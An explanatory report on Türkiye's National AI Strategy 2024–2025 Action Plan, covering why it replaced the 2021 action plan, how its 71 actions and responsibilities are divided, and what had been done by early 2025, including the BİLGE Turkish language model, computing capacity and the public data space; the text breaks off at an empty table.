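# Türkiye's National AI Strategy Action Plan for 2024–2025

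## The 2021 strategy and why its action plan was replaced

Türkiye's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2025 Action Plan (the 2024 plan), which the Turkish government published on 24 July 2024, lists 71 tasks due by the end of 2025. The tasks include work on computing power, data held by public bodies, and a Turkish large language model (an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to understand and produce language). Turkish planners call each task an "action", and each has a number and one or more responsible institutions.

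In 2021, the government adopted its first national AI policy, the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021–2025 (the 2021 strategy), and carried it out through a list of actions (the first action plan). The 2024 plan replaced the first action plan but left the strategy in force. A successor plan for 2026–2030 took effect in August 2026.

### What the 2021 strategy set out

The Turkish Presidency's Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Industry and Technology wrote the 2021 strategy. The Presidential Annual Programme for 2021 had given them the job, in line with the 11th Development Plan, the government's economic and social programme for 2019–2023. According to the Digital Transformation Office's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2021-2025* (2021), the drafters interviewed 16 ministries, 38 private-sector organisations, 26 universities and 103 individual experts,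 among others, and held two workshops. The strategy became official through Presidential Circular 2021/18, which appeared in the Official Gazette on 20 August 2021, and was publicly launched on 24 August.

The 2021 strategy has six priorities, divided into 24 objectives, with 119 measures to meet them. The measures are general, so the responsible institutions had to turn them into concrete actions, with the Office and the ministry coordinating the work. Because measures and actions are different units, comparing the strategy's 119 measures with the action plan's 71 actions does not show whether the programme grew or shrank.

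Each priority also had its own goals for 2025, and the table lists some of them. The "Public Data Space" in the third row is a planned shared platform where authorised users can analyse data held by public bodies. A "regulatory sandbox" is a supervised setting where companies can test products before full rules apply.

| Strategic priority | Objectives | Some of its goals for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
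| Training AI experts and increasing employment | 4 | 5,000 academics working on AI; at least 1,000 postgraduate theses |
| Supporting research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 4 | At least 15% of all R&D spending on AI; 1,000 AI start-ups |
| Easier access to quality data and technical infrastructure | 4 | At least 50 institutions in the Public Data Space; at least 1,000 open datasets |
| Regulation to speed up social and economic adaptation | 4 | At least 20 enterprises using a regulatory sandbox |
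| Stronger international cooperation | 3 | Participation in at least 100 cross-border AI projects |
| Faster structural and labour transformation | 5 | Awareness training for at least 50,000 government employees; AI in the smart-city work of at least 250 municipalities |

Above these goals the drafters placed seven results for the country as a whole, the headline targets. By the end of 2025:

- AI's contribution to GDP was to rise to 5%.
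- Employment in the field of AI was to rise to 50,000 people.
- Employment in AI in central and local government was to rise to 1,000 people.
- The number of people with a postgraduate degree in AI was to rise to 10,000.
- Public buyers were to give priority to AI applications from the local ecosystem, and the state was to support their commercialisation.
- Türkiye was to contribute actively to the regulatory and standards work of international organisations on reliable and responsible AI and on cross-border data sharing.
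- Türkiye was to rank among the top 20 countries in international AI indices.

Four of the seven targets are quantities and one is a rank. The other two, on procurement and international rule-making, have no threshold, so nobody can determine when Türkiye would have met them. The numerical targets are weak because the list doesn't define an AI job or include a method for calculating AI's share of GDP.

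### The institutions and their money

The Digital Transformation Office was set up in 2018 and worked on AI, e-government, cybersecurity and the digital transformation of the public sector. It coordinated other bodies' work, and its own engineers also built systems. Sayıştay, the Turkish court of accounts, noted in its audit for 2024 that the Office was exempt from the public procurement law and from the law on public financial management and control. Digital Policy Alert's *President adopted Decree No. 192* records that in December 2025 the President gave public-sector AI and digital government functions to the Cyber Security Directorate, with a new general directorate for public AI inside it.

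The Ministry of Industry and Technology was the Office's partner throughout. It ran support programmes for companies and shared the strategy's secretariat with the Office. Much of the technical capacity lay with TÜBİTAK, the Scientific and Technological Research Council of Türkiye, which funds research and runs its own institutes. Two of its units recur in the action plans:

- The BİLGEM AI Institute, founded in November 2020 within TÜBİTAK's informatics centre BİLGEM, helps client organisations turn AI into products. By early 2024 it had six competence centres, in fields such as smart manufacturing, farming, finance and education.
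- ULAKBİM is TÜBİTAK's academic network and computing centre. It runs TRUBA, the national computing service for researchers, which at the end of 2023 served 180 institutions and more than 6,000 researchers.

These details come from Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı's *Soru Önergesi Cevabı* (2024), a written answer that the minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, sent to parliament on 24 January 2024. Kacır also said that Türkiye's share in MareNostrum 5, a European supercomputer, had increased the computing capacity available to Turkish researchers about fivefold.

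A Steering Committee of deputy ministers and agency heads, chaired by the Vice President, set the overall direction. The strategy planned for an advisory group from business, universities and civil society to work beside the committee, and for coordination groups below it to handle the ministries' action plans. By 4 February 2025 the committee had met four times, roughly once a year since the launch. The meetings produced some decisions, and after one of them the Vice President, Cevdet Yılmaz, announced a committee on AI within the Turkish Standards Institute, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry establishes AI committee, VP says*. Expert working groups also met. In February 2025 a member of parliament, reading from the Office's presentation, counted seven groups with 144 members, and an official of the Office said that most of the members came from universities and companies.

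Kacır's January 2024 answer is also the clearest official statement on funding. Yunus Emre, a member of parliament for Istanbul, had asked eight questions, including how much the ministry had spent on AI research and development. Kacır answered all eight together and wrote that every institution in Türkiye carried out its AI activities within its own budget. An institution assigned an action therefore had to fund it from the same budget as its other commitments.

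The only large sum in the answer is the 14.3 billion lira, at constant 2024 prices, that TÜBİTAK provided for AI in universities and the public sector, supporting 3,876 projects and 2,389 scientists. That total begins in 2002, nineteen years before the strategy, so it does not measure what the strategy cost. *National AI Strategy* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates spending at €12.5 million a year, without a breakdown by institution or action. It is hard to know what that amount covers because the money was spread across many separate budgets.

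### What became of the first action plan

The main evidence on the first action plan is oral testimony that officials of the Digital Transformation Office gave to a parliamentary commission of inquiry on AI on 4 February 2025. The testimony is recorded in TBMM's *Tutanak Dergisi* (2025), the minutes of the Grand National Assembly of Türkiye (TBMM). Yusuf Tancan, the Office's acting head, told the commission that 60% of the plan had been completed.

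To illustrate the figure, Tancan said that universities had opened more AI programmes, young people had received scholarships and internships, and research centres had expanded their computing capacity. He also described individual projects under the strategy. In 2023 the Office and TÜBİTAK opened a call for AI systems that public institutions needed, with a budget of 10 million lira per project. They assessed 26 applications, and five projects went ahead. The Office had also developed a model that reads mammograms, which the Ministry of Health's cancer screening programme began to use on 6 February 2024. In the Office's tests on data from more than 700,000 people, the model detected 87% of actual cases (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90% of healthy people (its specificity).

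The remaining 40% took up a good part of the questioning. Selman Özboyacı, a member for Konya, wanted to know whether the update had lowered the completion rate. Tancan replied that the 60% belonged to the first plan alone, that the Office had given up some of its actions, and that others had moved to the new plan in slightly revised form. Furkan Civelek, who headed the Office's coordination department, then described how the Office had sorted them:

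1. Finished actions did not go into the 2024 plan at all.
2. The Office dropped actions whose absence would, in its view, do no serious harm and which newer technology had made pointless. Some of these were already partly done, and the Office wrote that progress off.
3. It revised other unfinished actions and carried them over.

Jülide Sarıeroğlu, a member for Ankara and a former minister, asked which fields the outdated actions belonged to, and whether they had gone out of date because nobody had worked on them. Civelek did not name any of the dropped actions. He instead described successes, above all in education, and said the Ministry of Health had set up its own AI department with a member of the Office's staff. He said of the public sector as a whole, "We are not in great shape," adding that it was only beginning to understand the subject and had an acute need for skilled people.

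The 60% figure counts completed actions, which are outputs such as training programmes or calls for projects. The headline targets concern results in the economy and the labour market, and these could be missed even if every action were completed. At the same hearing, the officials could not say how many people worked in AI in Türkiye, although one of the targets was 50,000 such jobs. They also did not give the total number of actions in the first plan, so the percentage cannot be converted into a count, and they did not say how much of the remaining 40% was dropped and how much was revised.

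Whether 60% is a good result depends on when the plan was due to end. Tancan described it as a plan for 2021 to 2024, which would make 60% a clear shortfall, but the official announcement of the change called it the 2021–2025 Action Plan. If the government stopped a plan of more than four years after about three, 60% completion is not far behind schedule. The second reading seems more natural because the strategy ran to the end of 2025, but the officials did not present the figure that way.

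No published monitoring report appears to support the number. Civelek mentioned "our reports" when he praised the education actions, so the Office evidently kept some internal record, but neither he nor Tancan cited a document that members could consult. The OECD database entry on the *National AI Strategy*, last updated on 25 December 2025, has "No" under both evaluation and public evaluation results. It has "Yes" under monitoring, but the description there only repeats one of the strategy's 24 objectives, which concerns public support for AI technologies and has little to do with monitoring the action plan.

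On 11 February 2025, a week after the hearing, Sarıgül (2025), an opposition member of parliament for Erzincan, put a written question to the Vice President that listed all seven headline targets. He asked how far the government had implemented the strategy and requested end-of-2024 figures for AI's contribution to GDP and for AI employment. In the successor plan, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (Sanayi ve Teknoloji Bakanlığı, 2026), the ministry gave a general verdict, crediting the 2021 strategy and the 2024 plan together with having built up strong institutional experience.

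### Why the government revised the plan

The Steering Committee decided to update the action plan. Mondaq's *The National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan*, a legal briefing, gives the official reasons as recent developments in AI and the country's needs, within the framework of the 12th Development Plan.

The technological reason Tancan gave was that ChatGPT did not exist when the Office issued the first action plan. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, more than a year after the strategy's launch, and Tancan said it had changed many people's outlook. The 2021 strategy did include a goal of at least one global initiative in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. But its priorities and headline targets do not mention large language models or generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content.

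The other reason was administrative. The 2021 strategy was tied to the 11th Development Plan, which ended in 2023. The 12th covers 2024–2028, and Moroğlu Arseven's *Recent Developments in AI* describes the July 2024 update as a step taken in accordance with it. Without the update, the original action plan would have been out of line with the government's current development plan for its last two years.

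The 2021 strategy was always likely to be revised. The Digital Transformation Office called it "exploratory", because it was the country's first and the technology was moving fast, and expected to review needs and opportunities while carrying it out. Civelek later told the commission that anyone who writes a five-year AI strategy will find it close to impossible to foresee the fourth year, and that the government had set up the Steering Committee partly so that it could intervene before the period ended. These are fair reasons for changing the plan, but weaker ones for dropping actions without publishing a list of them, since outsiders cannot tell which actions new technology had made obsolete and which had stalled.

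Civelek thought that many parts of the 2021 strategy already looked primitive and that the new action plan had dealt with only some of them. He expected the government to extend the strategy by perhaps a year, because not all the actions were finished, and to write a new one in 2026 or 2027. For the time being, the Office was emphasizing skills, generative AI and the use of AI in companies.

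## What the July 2024 plan ordered, and from whom

The 2024 plan, the Government of Turkey's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2024-2025 Eylem Planı*, is a 14-page table with no introduction or notes. Each row gives a number, the strategic priority, the responsible institution, the related institutions, and a description of the action, usually one sentence long. An unofficial English translation, AGORA's *National AI Strategy 2024-2025 Action Plan (Turkey)* (2024), is available in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

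The plan has the same six priorities as the 2021 strategy. The first digit of each action's number shows its priority, so action 2.2 comes under priority 2.

| Priority | Actions | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI experts and employment | 20 | School curricula, teacher training, degree programmes, scholarships abroad, a "TechVisa" programme to attract talent |
| 2. Research, entrepreneurship and innovation | 11 | A Turkish language model, support for small firms, patent guidance, work with venture capital funds |
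| 3. Data and technical infrastructure | 4 | Computing capacity, the public data space, data governance |
| 4. Regulation and social adaptation | 11 | National AI rules, audit tools, an AI literacy campaign, studies of AI's effects |
| 5. International cooperation | 6 | A committee to follow international work on AI, links with the Turkic republics and the Turkish diaspora |
| 6. Structural and labour transformation | 19 | AI projects in public bodies, certification, retraining, a national AI portal |

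Skills account for the largest share of the plan's 71 actions. About 30 concern teaching, retraining or certifying people, including ten listed under other priorities. The Digital Transformation Office's other two emphases, generative AI and AI use by companies, have far fewer actions. Five deal directly with generative AI, and one (2.4) sets up a support programme for small and medium-sized firms that adopt Turkish AI products.

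The number of actions in an area is a poor guide to its importance. Building national computing capacity is a single action, but it could easily cost more than all the curriculum work combined.

### The language-model actions

Action 2.2, the central action on generative AI, required the Ministry of Industry and Technology and TÜBİTAK to develop a Turkish large language model and set up a "Turkish Large Language Model Community" through which volunteers and the wider AI sector could contribute. The text does not specify the model's size, who could use it, whether the developers would release it openly, or whether they would train it from scratch. A small model adapted from a foreign one would therefore meet the requirement.

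Tancan, the Office's acting head, told the parliamentary commission in February 2025 that such models need a very large amount of digitised text and powerful graphics processors, which makes them expensive and slow to develop, according to the minutes published by TBMM. The four other actions were meant to provide standards, applications, data and know-how:

- **2.1:** an expert committee to set technical and ethical standards for generative models developed in Türkiye, and to manage that process. The related institutions include the Turkish Language Association, the Turkish Historical Society and the state body for manuscripts.
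- **2.3:** national competitions for Turkish generative AI applications.
- **5.2:** arrangements to obtain data from the Turkic republics for Turkish language models, and to promote the finished model's use there.
- **5.3:** cooperation with countries that develop their own large language models, or with global companies in the field, to share knowledge and experience.

The Ministry of Industry and Technology is responsible for all five actions, always with at least one partner. TÜBİTAK shares responsibility for building the model, but it is only a related institution for the two actions that would bring in foreign data and expertise. The ministry's partner for those two is the Digital Transformation Office, which is only a related institution for building the model. This split could work if the ministry coordinated closely, but the table includes no procedure for coordination.

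Action 5.2 also leaves open whether the plan intends a multilingual model. Kazakh, Uzbek and Azerbaijani are related to Turkish but are separate languages, so text from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Azerbaijan would be most useful for such a model. The action refers only to Turkish models, and Action 2.2 does not mention other languages.

### Computing and public data

Action 3.1 required the Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure and TÜBİTAK to analyse what processors the country needed for AI, including generative models, and to build up capacity. The stated aim was to make Türkiye a global player in AI. Action 3.3 required TÜBİTAK alone to draw up a common reference architecture for high-performance computing, a technical template that centres could follow when they build or expand their systems.

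At the same hearing Tancan's colleague Civelek explained why shared computing was needed. He said small and medium-sized firms struggled to get graphics processors because of the cost, and that it was impossible, both in theory and financially, for everyone to build their own infrastructure. He named computing and good data as the two main gaps to close before AI could contribute 5% of GDP. These are the subjects of priority 3, which has the fewest actions.

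The public data space, action 3.2, is a good example of how the table works. The action has three parts:

1. Take an inventory of the data that public bodies hold.
2. Set up a "Central Public Data Space".
3. Develop ways to make the data available to researchers and technology developers.

Three institutions are responsible: the Digital Transformation Office, the Turkish Statistical Institute and TÜBİTAK. Eight more are related institutions. Some, such as the Social Security Institution and the Revenue Administration, hold valuable data. Others have a legal or financial role, such as the Personal Data Protection Authority and the Presidency of Strategy and Budget, which prepares the state budget.

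The table does not define what a related institution must do. The Revenue Administration, for example, might have to hand over data, comment on a draft or just attend meetings. The table also does not divide the work among the three responsible institutions, so if the inventory were late, an outsider could not tell which one was at fault.

The intended users are also unclear. Tancan described the data space as an adaptation of a European Union concept and said it would serve authorised researchers, mainly experts in public institutions. His example was farming, where analysts could combine data from the Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, the weather service and the state water authority. Action 3.2 also promises access to technology developers, a group that would normally include private companies.

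Rules for such access belong under action 3.4, which required the Digital Transformation Office to improve the regulation of data governance. At the hearing, Ednan Arslan, a member of parliament for İzmir, asked whether someone who had founded a company to build an artificial pancreas could get the necessary health data from the state, and by what criteria. Civelek replied that there was no very clear rule at that point.

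### Rules, audits and the trust stamp

Action 4.1 is the main regulatory action. It called for national rules on developing and using AI systems and on placing products that contain AI on the market, in line with international norms. The Ministry of Industry and Technology, the Digital Transformation Office and the Ministry of Trade are responsible. The action does not identify the norms, but Tancan told the commission that the government was working on alignment with the European Union's AI Act. That law sorts AI systems by risk and places duties on the companies behind them. He called this alignment very important for Turkish manufacturers, who would need certification to sell products with AI in the EU.

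The choice between a law and a lower-level regulation also remained open. Tancan said some people thought the government should start with regulations because they were quicker. His office accepted that approach as long as a law followed without delay.

Several other actions would supply the means of checking AI systems:

| Action | What it required | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | A guide to the legal assessment of AI applications | Ministry of Justice |
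| 4.5 | A framework for analysing impact on AI values and principles | Digital Transformation Office |
| 4.6 | Tools for auditing trustworthy AI | TÜBİTAK |
| 4.7 | Audit guides on "algorithmic accountability", and mechanisms for technical audits | TÜBİTAK |
| 6.2 | A certification programme for AI risk management | Digital Transformation Office, Turkish Standards Institute |
| 6.3 | A "Trustworthy AI Stamp" | Turkish Standards Institute, TÜBİTAK |

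Together these actions form a fairly complete system. Auditors would get guides and software, and companies could obtain a certificate for how they manage risk and a stamp for AI applications. The weak point is that the table gives no dates or sequence for the work. The plan describes the stamp as part of a mechanism for auditing applications and their legal compliance, but auditors can't check compliance with AI rules that don't exist yet, and those rules depended on action 4.1. The institutions could therefore have designed the stamp before anyone knew what the rules would require. It is also unclear how the certificate relates to the stamp, and a different pair of institutions is responsible for each.

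The plan listed the Personal Data Protection Authority as a related institution for five actions but did not make it responsible for any, and did not list it under 4.1. This is surprising because many AI systems process personal data. The ministries could still have consulted the authority, but the plan did not require them to.

### How responsibility was divided

Twenty-two named institutions are responsible for at least one action. Fifty-six actions have a single responsible institution, and 14 are joint. The remaining action, 6.4, is for public bodies to carry out projects that lead the spread of AI. The table lists "all relevant institutions" as both responsible and related for it, so in practice no particular institution has to answer for it.

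The largest shares are as follows. The totals overlap because joint actions count once for each partner.

| Institution | Alone | Jointly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜBİTAK | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| Ministry of Industry and Technology | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Digital Transformation Office | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Ministry of National Education | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| Presidential Human Resources Office | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Turkish Employment Agency | 3 | 1 | 4 |
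| Council of Higher Education | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first four institutions are responsible, alone or jointly, for 49 of the 71 actions. In addition to its 18 actions, TÜBİTAK is a related institution for another 18. Its actions are unusually varied and include fellowships for postdoctoral researchers (2.8), audit tools, the national AI portal (6.12) and a basic research group inside the BİLGEM AI Institute (6.7). If each institution paid from its own budget, as the minister had described in January 2024, much of the plan depended on what TÜBİTAK could afford.

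This division mostly follows the legal duties described in the Government of Turkey's *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi*, the Turkish text of the 2021 strategy. A 2019 decree gave the Digital Transformation Office a department to lead and coordinate AI in the public sector. A 2020 decree tasked the Ministry of Industry and Technology with strengthening the research and production skills of people and businesses in fields such as AI. Accordingly, the 2024 plan made the Office responsible for an inventory of public-sector AI projects (6.5) and the ministry for one of AI companies and products (2.6). An exception is 6.8, on policy and legislation against AI-powered cyber threats. Although the Office worked on cybersecurity, the ministry is responsible for 6.8 and the Office is only a related institution.

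The plan lists universities, NGOs and private companies only as related institutions. It names the "private sector" as a whole only twice, under the competitions in 2.3 and under 2.7, a scheme to persuade global technology firms to do AI research in Türkiye. It does not name the ministries of health, agriculture or energy, though several actions cover "all ministries". The plan is therefore organised around general capacities such as skills and computing, with little about particular sectors beyond education.

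### What the table leaves out

No action in the Government of Turkey's table has a budget, its own deadline, a target quantity or a measure of success. The only time limit is the end of 2025, about 17 months after publication, and it applies to both a project management guide (6.9) and a national language model.

These details do not seem to have been lost in copying. The pages of the Turkish table are numbered 1 to 14, and the last ends with action 71. AGORA's translation, which links to an official source, has the same five fields for every action. Neither version includes an annex. The government may have kept a more detailed version for internal use, but none appears to be public.

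How much this matters depends on the action. Anyone can check whether a committee, a guide or a portal exists, although not whether it is any good. Other actions are worded so loosely that it is hard to see how they could fail. Under Action 1.2, support for researchers and the number of recipients were to rise, but the plan gives no starting figure or size for either increase. With high inflation, a rise in lira may not be a rise in real terms. Action 5.4 only requires the Office to follow work on the free and secure movement of data between countries. Under Action 4.9, the Turkish Statistical Institute was to update the official statistics programme "if deemed necessary", so it could complete the action without changing anything.

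Actions 1.9 and 6.15 have nearly the same text. Both call for national occupational standards and qualifications in AI, with a system for assessing them. The Vocational Qualifications Authority is responsible for both, and only the related institutions differ. The plan therefore has at most 70 distinct actions, and counting all 71 in a completion rate would count this work twice. Actions 4.11, 6.14 and 6.19 also overlap, since they all concern AI's effects on occupations or sectors. The Presidential Human Resources Office is responsible for the first two and the Ministry of Labour for the third.

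Other slips suggest hurried editing. The plan lists the Ministry of Trade as both the responsible institution and a related one for 4.1, and does the same with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs for 5.1.

The duplicated action, defining AI occupations, was important because the headline target of 50,000 AI jobs depended on it. The 2021 strategy had acknowledged that Türkiye lacked sound data on AI employment because its occupational classifications were inadequate, and that it had to define AI occupations first. The 2024 plan still listed those definitions as work to be done.

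A comparison with the first action plan has to go through the strategy itself, which contains measures and goals but not the individual actions. The strategy left ministries to prepare action plans of their own, so the 2024 plan is clearer in one respect: a single table shows who is responsible for what. But the strategy also had numbers. The Government of Turkey's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021), its English edition, includes goals that correspond closely to several of the later actions:

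| Subject | Goal in the 2021 strategy | Action in the 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Trust stamp or seal | At least 100 applications with the seal | 6.3: create the stamp |
| Public data space | At least 50 institutions included | 3.2: set up the data space |
| Shared high-performance computing | Access for at least 200 public institutions and enterprises | 3.1: analyse needs and build capacity |
| Joint development laboratories | At least 100 projects | 6.13: set up the laboratories |
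| Public AI ecosystem | At least 40 projects | 6.1: open new calls for projects |

The 2021 strategy remained in force, so these goals still applied and the government did not need to repeat them in the plan. The goal of 100 approved applications would be a sensible measure of success for the stamp, but none of the goals fits the Turkish language model. The closest is a single global initiative in natural language processing. The table also contains no references to the goals, so readers have to match them to the actions. In three of the five rows above, the 2024 action was to create something that the 2021 goal had assumed would be widely used by 2025.

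The new list omits some subjects from the 2021 strategy, such as the regulatory sandbox. Officials left out both finished and abandoned actions, so the omission alone does not show what happened to the sandbox.

### Reactions in 2024

The reactions published in 2024 seem to have come almost entirely from law firms and consultancies writing for clients, with little press coverage. The most detailed is *2024-2025 Action Plan on Artificial Intelligence Strategy Published*, an alert that the law firm Esin Attorney Partnership released before the EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The firm had expected Türkiye to draft its own AI rules in the following years, and it called the plan "a significant development" because the plan included actions on regulation. The alert's list of 14 significant actions covers national rules, audits, the trust stamp and intellectual property, but leaves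 out the Turkish language model and computing capacity.

The table lists NGOs, universities and private companies only as related institutions, so Esin Attorney Partnership overstated their role when it told clients they would take responsibility for achieving the actions.

A short briefing on Mondaq listed generative AI and Turkish language models first among the plan's areas of focus, followed by research and start-ups, computing and data, and the workforce. But four of the five actions it highlighted were about legislation, legal guidance, impact analysis or intellectual property, and the fifth was the committee on standards for generative models. In a note for the consultancy CottGroup on 27 August, Güneş and Akdağ (2024) wrote that the plan concentrated on key areas to use resources more efficiently.

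These notes were meant to alert clients to possible new rules, so they understandably focused on regulation and did not assess whether the plan was feasible. None of them mentioned that the actions had no budgets, individual deadlines or measures of success.

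## What was carried out between July 2024 and the end of 2025

A parliamentary commission visited TÜBİTAK in Ankara on 3 February 2025 and questioned the Digital Transformation Office the next day. TBMM's minutes of the visit, *TÜBİTAK Ankara Çalışma Ziyareti Tutanakları* (2025), and of the hearing are the main evidence on most actions.

In February 2025, the plan was six months old and had eleven months to run, so any status in the table with that date is interim. The institutions may have finished the work later.

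| Action | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Turkish language model | Partly done by the deadline | In development in February 2025; not open to the public in June 2026; release set for 11 December 2026 |
| 2.1 Standards committee; 2.2 volunteer community | Planned, February 2025 | TÜBİTAK listed both among its tasks |
| 3.1 Computing capacity | Partly done, February 2025 | A national supercomputer in use and a share in a European one, but little money for large purchases |
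| 3.2 Public data space | Partly done, February 2025 | Pilot under way |
| 6.1 New calls for public-sector projects | Done as worded | Second call opened in 2024; its projects had not started by February 2025 |
| 4.1 National AI rules | In preparation, February 2025 | Preliminary legal work on alignment with EU law |
| 6.2 Certification for AI risk management | Partly done, February 2025 | Standard adopted and auditors trained; certification not yet begun |
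| 6.3 Trustworthy AI Stamp | In preparation, February 2025 | Three institutions were designing it |

### The Turkish language model

TÜBİTAK's model is BİLGE, a family of Turkish language models from BİLGEM. During the February 2025 visit, Mehmet Haklıdır, director of the BİLGEM AI Institute, said his team was building BİLGE with open-source technology but training it on Turkish text they had cleaned themselves, so that they knew what it was learning from.

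Developers measure such text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The institute had collected close to 1 trillion tokens, which Haklıdır said was almost all the Turkish on the web, and about 300 billion were left after cleaning. He said in his presentation that the team had already trained the model on 300 billion tokens, but in answer to a later question he said the team expected to reach that number in mid-February. He considered 300 billion enough for a first stage of use.

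The goal was 1 trillion tokens, which in his view would represent the language very well. The Turkish web had yielded less than a third of that in usable text. To find more, the institute was transcribing lesson recordings from the Ministry of National Education and was in talks with the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, the broadcaster TRT and the National Library. These sources would have had to supply about 700 billion tokens, unless the team filtered its data less strictly.

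TÜBİTAK funded the project itself, and nine months remained. On that schedule, the institute would have finished in early November 2025, before the plan's deadline, with a model that could also process images and sound at a basic level.

TÜBİTAK did not release the model to the public in 2025. On 13 June 2026 it announced that BİLGE was not yet open for general use (Haberler, *TÜBİTAK, Türkçe dil modeli altyapısı "Bilge"nin henüz genel kullanıma açılmadığını bildirdi*, 2026). Two weeks later Kaya reported that final preparations were under way (*Türkiye'nin yerli yapay zekası BİLGE kullanıma açılacak*, 2026), and a month after that Haberler reported that the model was opening (*Yerli dil modeli 'BİLGE' kullanıma açılıyor*, 2026). TÜBİTAK has now set the release for noon on 11 December 2026 (Anadolu Ajansı, *Türk yapay zekası "BİLGE" 11 Aralık'ta halkın hizmetine sunulacak*, 2026), more than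 eleven months after the deadline.

Action 2.2 did not require a release, so a finished model that stayed inside TÜBİTAK at the end of 2025 could have met its wording. But Haklıdır described the purpose as giving Turkish start-ups and universities a model to build on if foreign companies ever withheld their technology, and an unreleased model would not have done that.

Users will choose a BİLGE model on the project's website, accept a licence and install the model on their own systems. TÜBİTAK does not plan to run a chat service like ChatGPT. There are five models, according to TGRT Haber's *Türkiye'nin yerli yapay zekası BİLGE'nin yayın tarihi belli oldu* (2026), and TÜBİTAK will not receive the data that users enter. Anadolu Ajansı's examples of possible uses are answering questions about legislation at a public agency, examining financial reports at a bank and summarising clinical notes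 at a hospital. This arrangement suits organisations with confidential data, but they need their own hardware, which small firms already found hard to afford.

*Sıfırdan eğitildi* (Özay, 2026) reports that the models will be free and that TÜBİTAK trained them from scratch. This fits Haklıdır's earlier statement that the institute was not starting from anyone else's pre-trained material. If TÜBİTAK did train the models from scratch, it did more than the plan required.

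There is little evidence of how good BİLGE is. It scored 44.44 out of 50 for "cultural translation", according to Haberler's *Yerli dil modeli BİLGE, Türkçe odaklı vitrine çıkıyor* (2026). That is a high mark, but without other models' scores on the same test, it does not show whether BİLGE is better than the alternatives. The score also covers only one of the intended uses, which include writing, summarising and analysing documents.

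The case for a state model rested partly on the weaknesses of foreign ones. Haklıdır said Turkish made up about 1.6% of ChatGPT's training data, a figure he took from leaked information, and 2% of Google Gemini's. In his view, such models mostly translated into Turkish from other languages and reflected American attitudes.

Haklıdır also thought a shared model would save Turkish companies from duplicating work. If every bank trained its own Turkish model for a customer-service chatbot, each would pay to solve the same problem without gaining an advantage over the others. A bank could instead train TÜBİTAK's general model further on financial data. In his own assessment in February 2025, TÜBİTAK was the only institution in Türkiye developing such a model. The long wait for its release gave companies time to find other solutions.

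He mentioned the two supporting bodies only briefly. TÜBİTAK's tasks included helping to set technical and ethical standards for generative AI and creating the volunteer community. The community was meant to involve companies and researchers while the model was being built, so it would lose much of its value if it formed only after release.

### Computing power

The commission also toured ULAKBİM's data centre, which houses ARF ACC. Fatih Dönmez, who chaired the commission, called it Türkiye's most powerful supercomputer. TÜBİTAK's president, Orhan Aydın, said researchers used the centre's computers to model the country's future climate, among other things, so AI developers share them with other users.

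Mehmet Mirat Satoğlu, the director of ULAKBİM, described two ways of using computers abroad. Both go through EuroHPC, a joint European supercomputing programme in which Türkiye is a partner:

- Turkish researchers and companies can apply for time at the programme's centres.
- Türkiye has a share of about 10% in the capacity of a machine in Barcelona, which Satoğlu ranked eleventh in the world. He did not name it, but it is almost certainly MareNostrum 5, in which the industry minister had reported a Turkish share a year earlier.

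Türkiye had also joined Spain, Portugal and Romania in a consortium for an "AI factory", a centre for AI development planned in Barcelona for 2026.

These arrangements partly help the small firms that, according to Civelek, struggled to get graphics processors. A firm can apply for European computing time without buying anything. But the application must be approved, and time on a shared research machine is a poor substitute for processors that run a commercial product every day.

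Money was the larger obstacle. Satoğlu estimated that 1,700 graphics processors for a single project would cost about $60 million, and 50,000 about $2.5 billion. He said Türkiye was still some way from investing on that scale. This falls far short of the plan's aim of making the country a global player through its processing capacity.

Members also asked about a US export rule, signed shortly before but not yet in force, that would limit AI chip sales to many countries. Haklıdır said countries in Türkiye's position would be limited to 50,000 processors a year, and could double that by meeting certain conditions. He did not expect the limit to hold Türkiye back. He was probably right, since on Satoğlu's figures the country would have run out of money long before reaching it.

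Another TÜBİTAK expert, Fatih Sinan Esen, pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model had shown that developers could get good results with fewer chips. Utku Çakırözer, a member for Eskişehir, saw a "protective reflex" in this answer and said the commission needed to hear why Türkiye faced restrictions and how to overcome them. His criticism was fair, because DeepSeek's success did not make processors easier for a Turkish firm to obtain. Satoğlu argued more carefully, valuing DeepSeek as proof that a latecomer could compete with about 2,000 processors instead of 100,000, but still wanting Türkiye to invest more.

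BİLGEM had also begun to design a Turkish graphics processor. In February 2025 its engineers were working on the first architectures and hoped that a private company would later turn the design into a product. The project was at too early a stage to ease the shortage before the end of 2025.

### The public data space

In February 2025, the Digital Transformation Office was still piloting the public data space with the Turkish Statistical Institute. Tancan, the Office's acting head, spoke of the platform itself in the future tense.

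The plan also made TÜBİTAK responsible for this action. Haklıdır said the data space would draw on the infrastructure and experience of ULAKBİM and the AI Institute, but Tancan described the project as a partnership between the Office and the statistics institute. The two accounts are compatible if TÜBİTAK's role was to supply the computers.

A pilot with the statistics institute is a sensible start, because its staff already know how to handle confidential data. The harder steps, which make the platform useful, are getting ministries to contribute data they have never combined before and telling outsiders on what terms they can use it. Tancan mentioned a project on those terms that Türkiye had led within the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group. It covered the public sector's role as a supplier of data for AI and examined how governments could share data with companies, the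 question that Turkish rules had not settled.

### Calls for public-sector projects

The calls that match public agencies with AI developers work in three steps, as Aydın explained to the commission:

1. An agency describes a problem in its services.
2. The AI Institute turns the problem into technical requirements, with the Digital Transformation Office coordinating.
3. TÜBİTAK publishes the call, and companies offer solutions, much as they would in a tender.

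His examples of agencies that had worked with TÜBİTAK in this way were the patent office, the court of accounts, the Social Security Institution and the statistics institute.

| | 2023 call | 2024 call |
|---|---|---|
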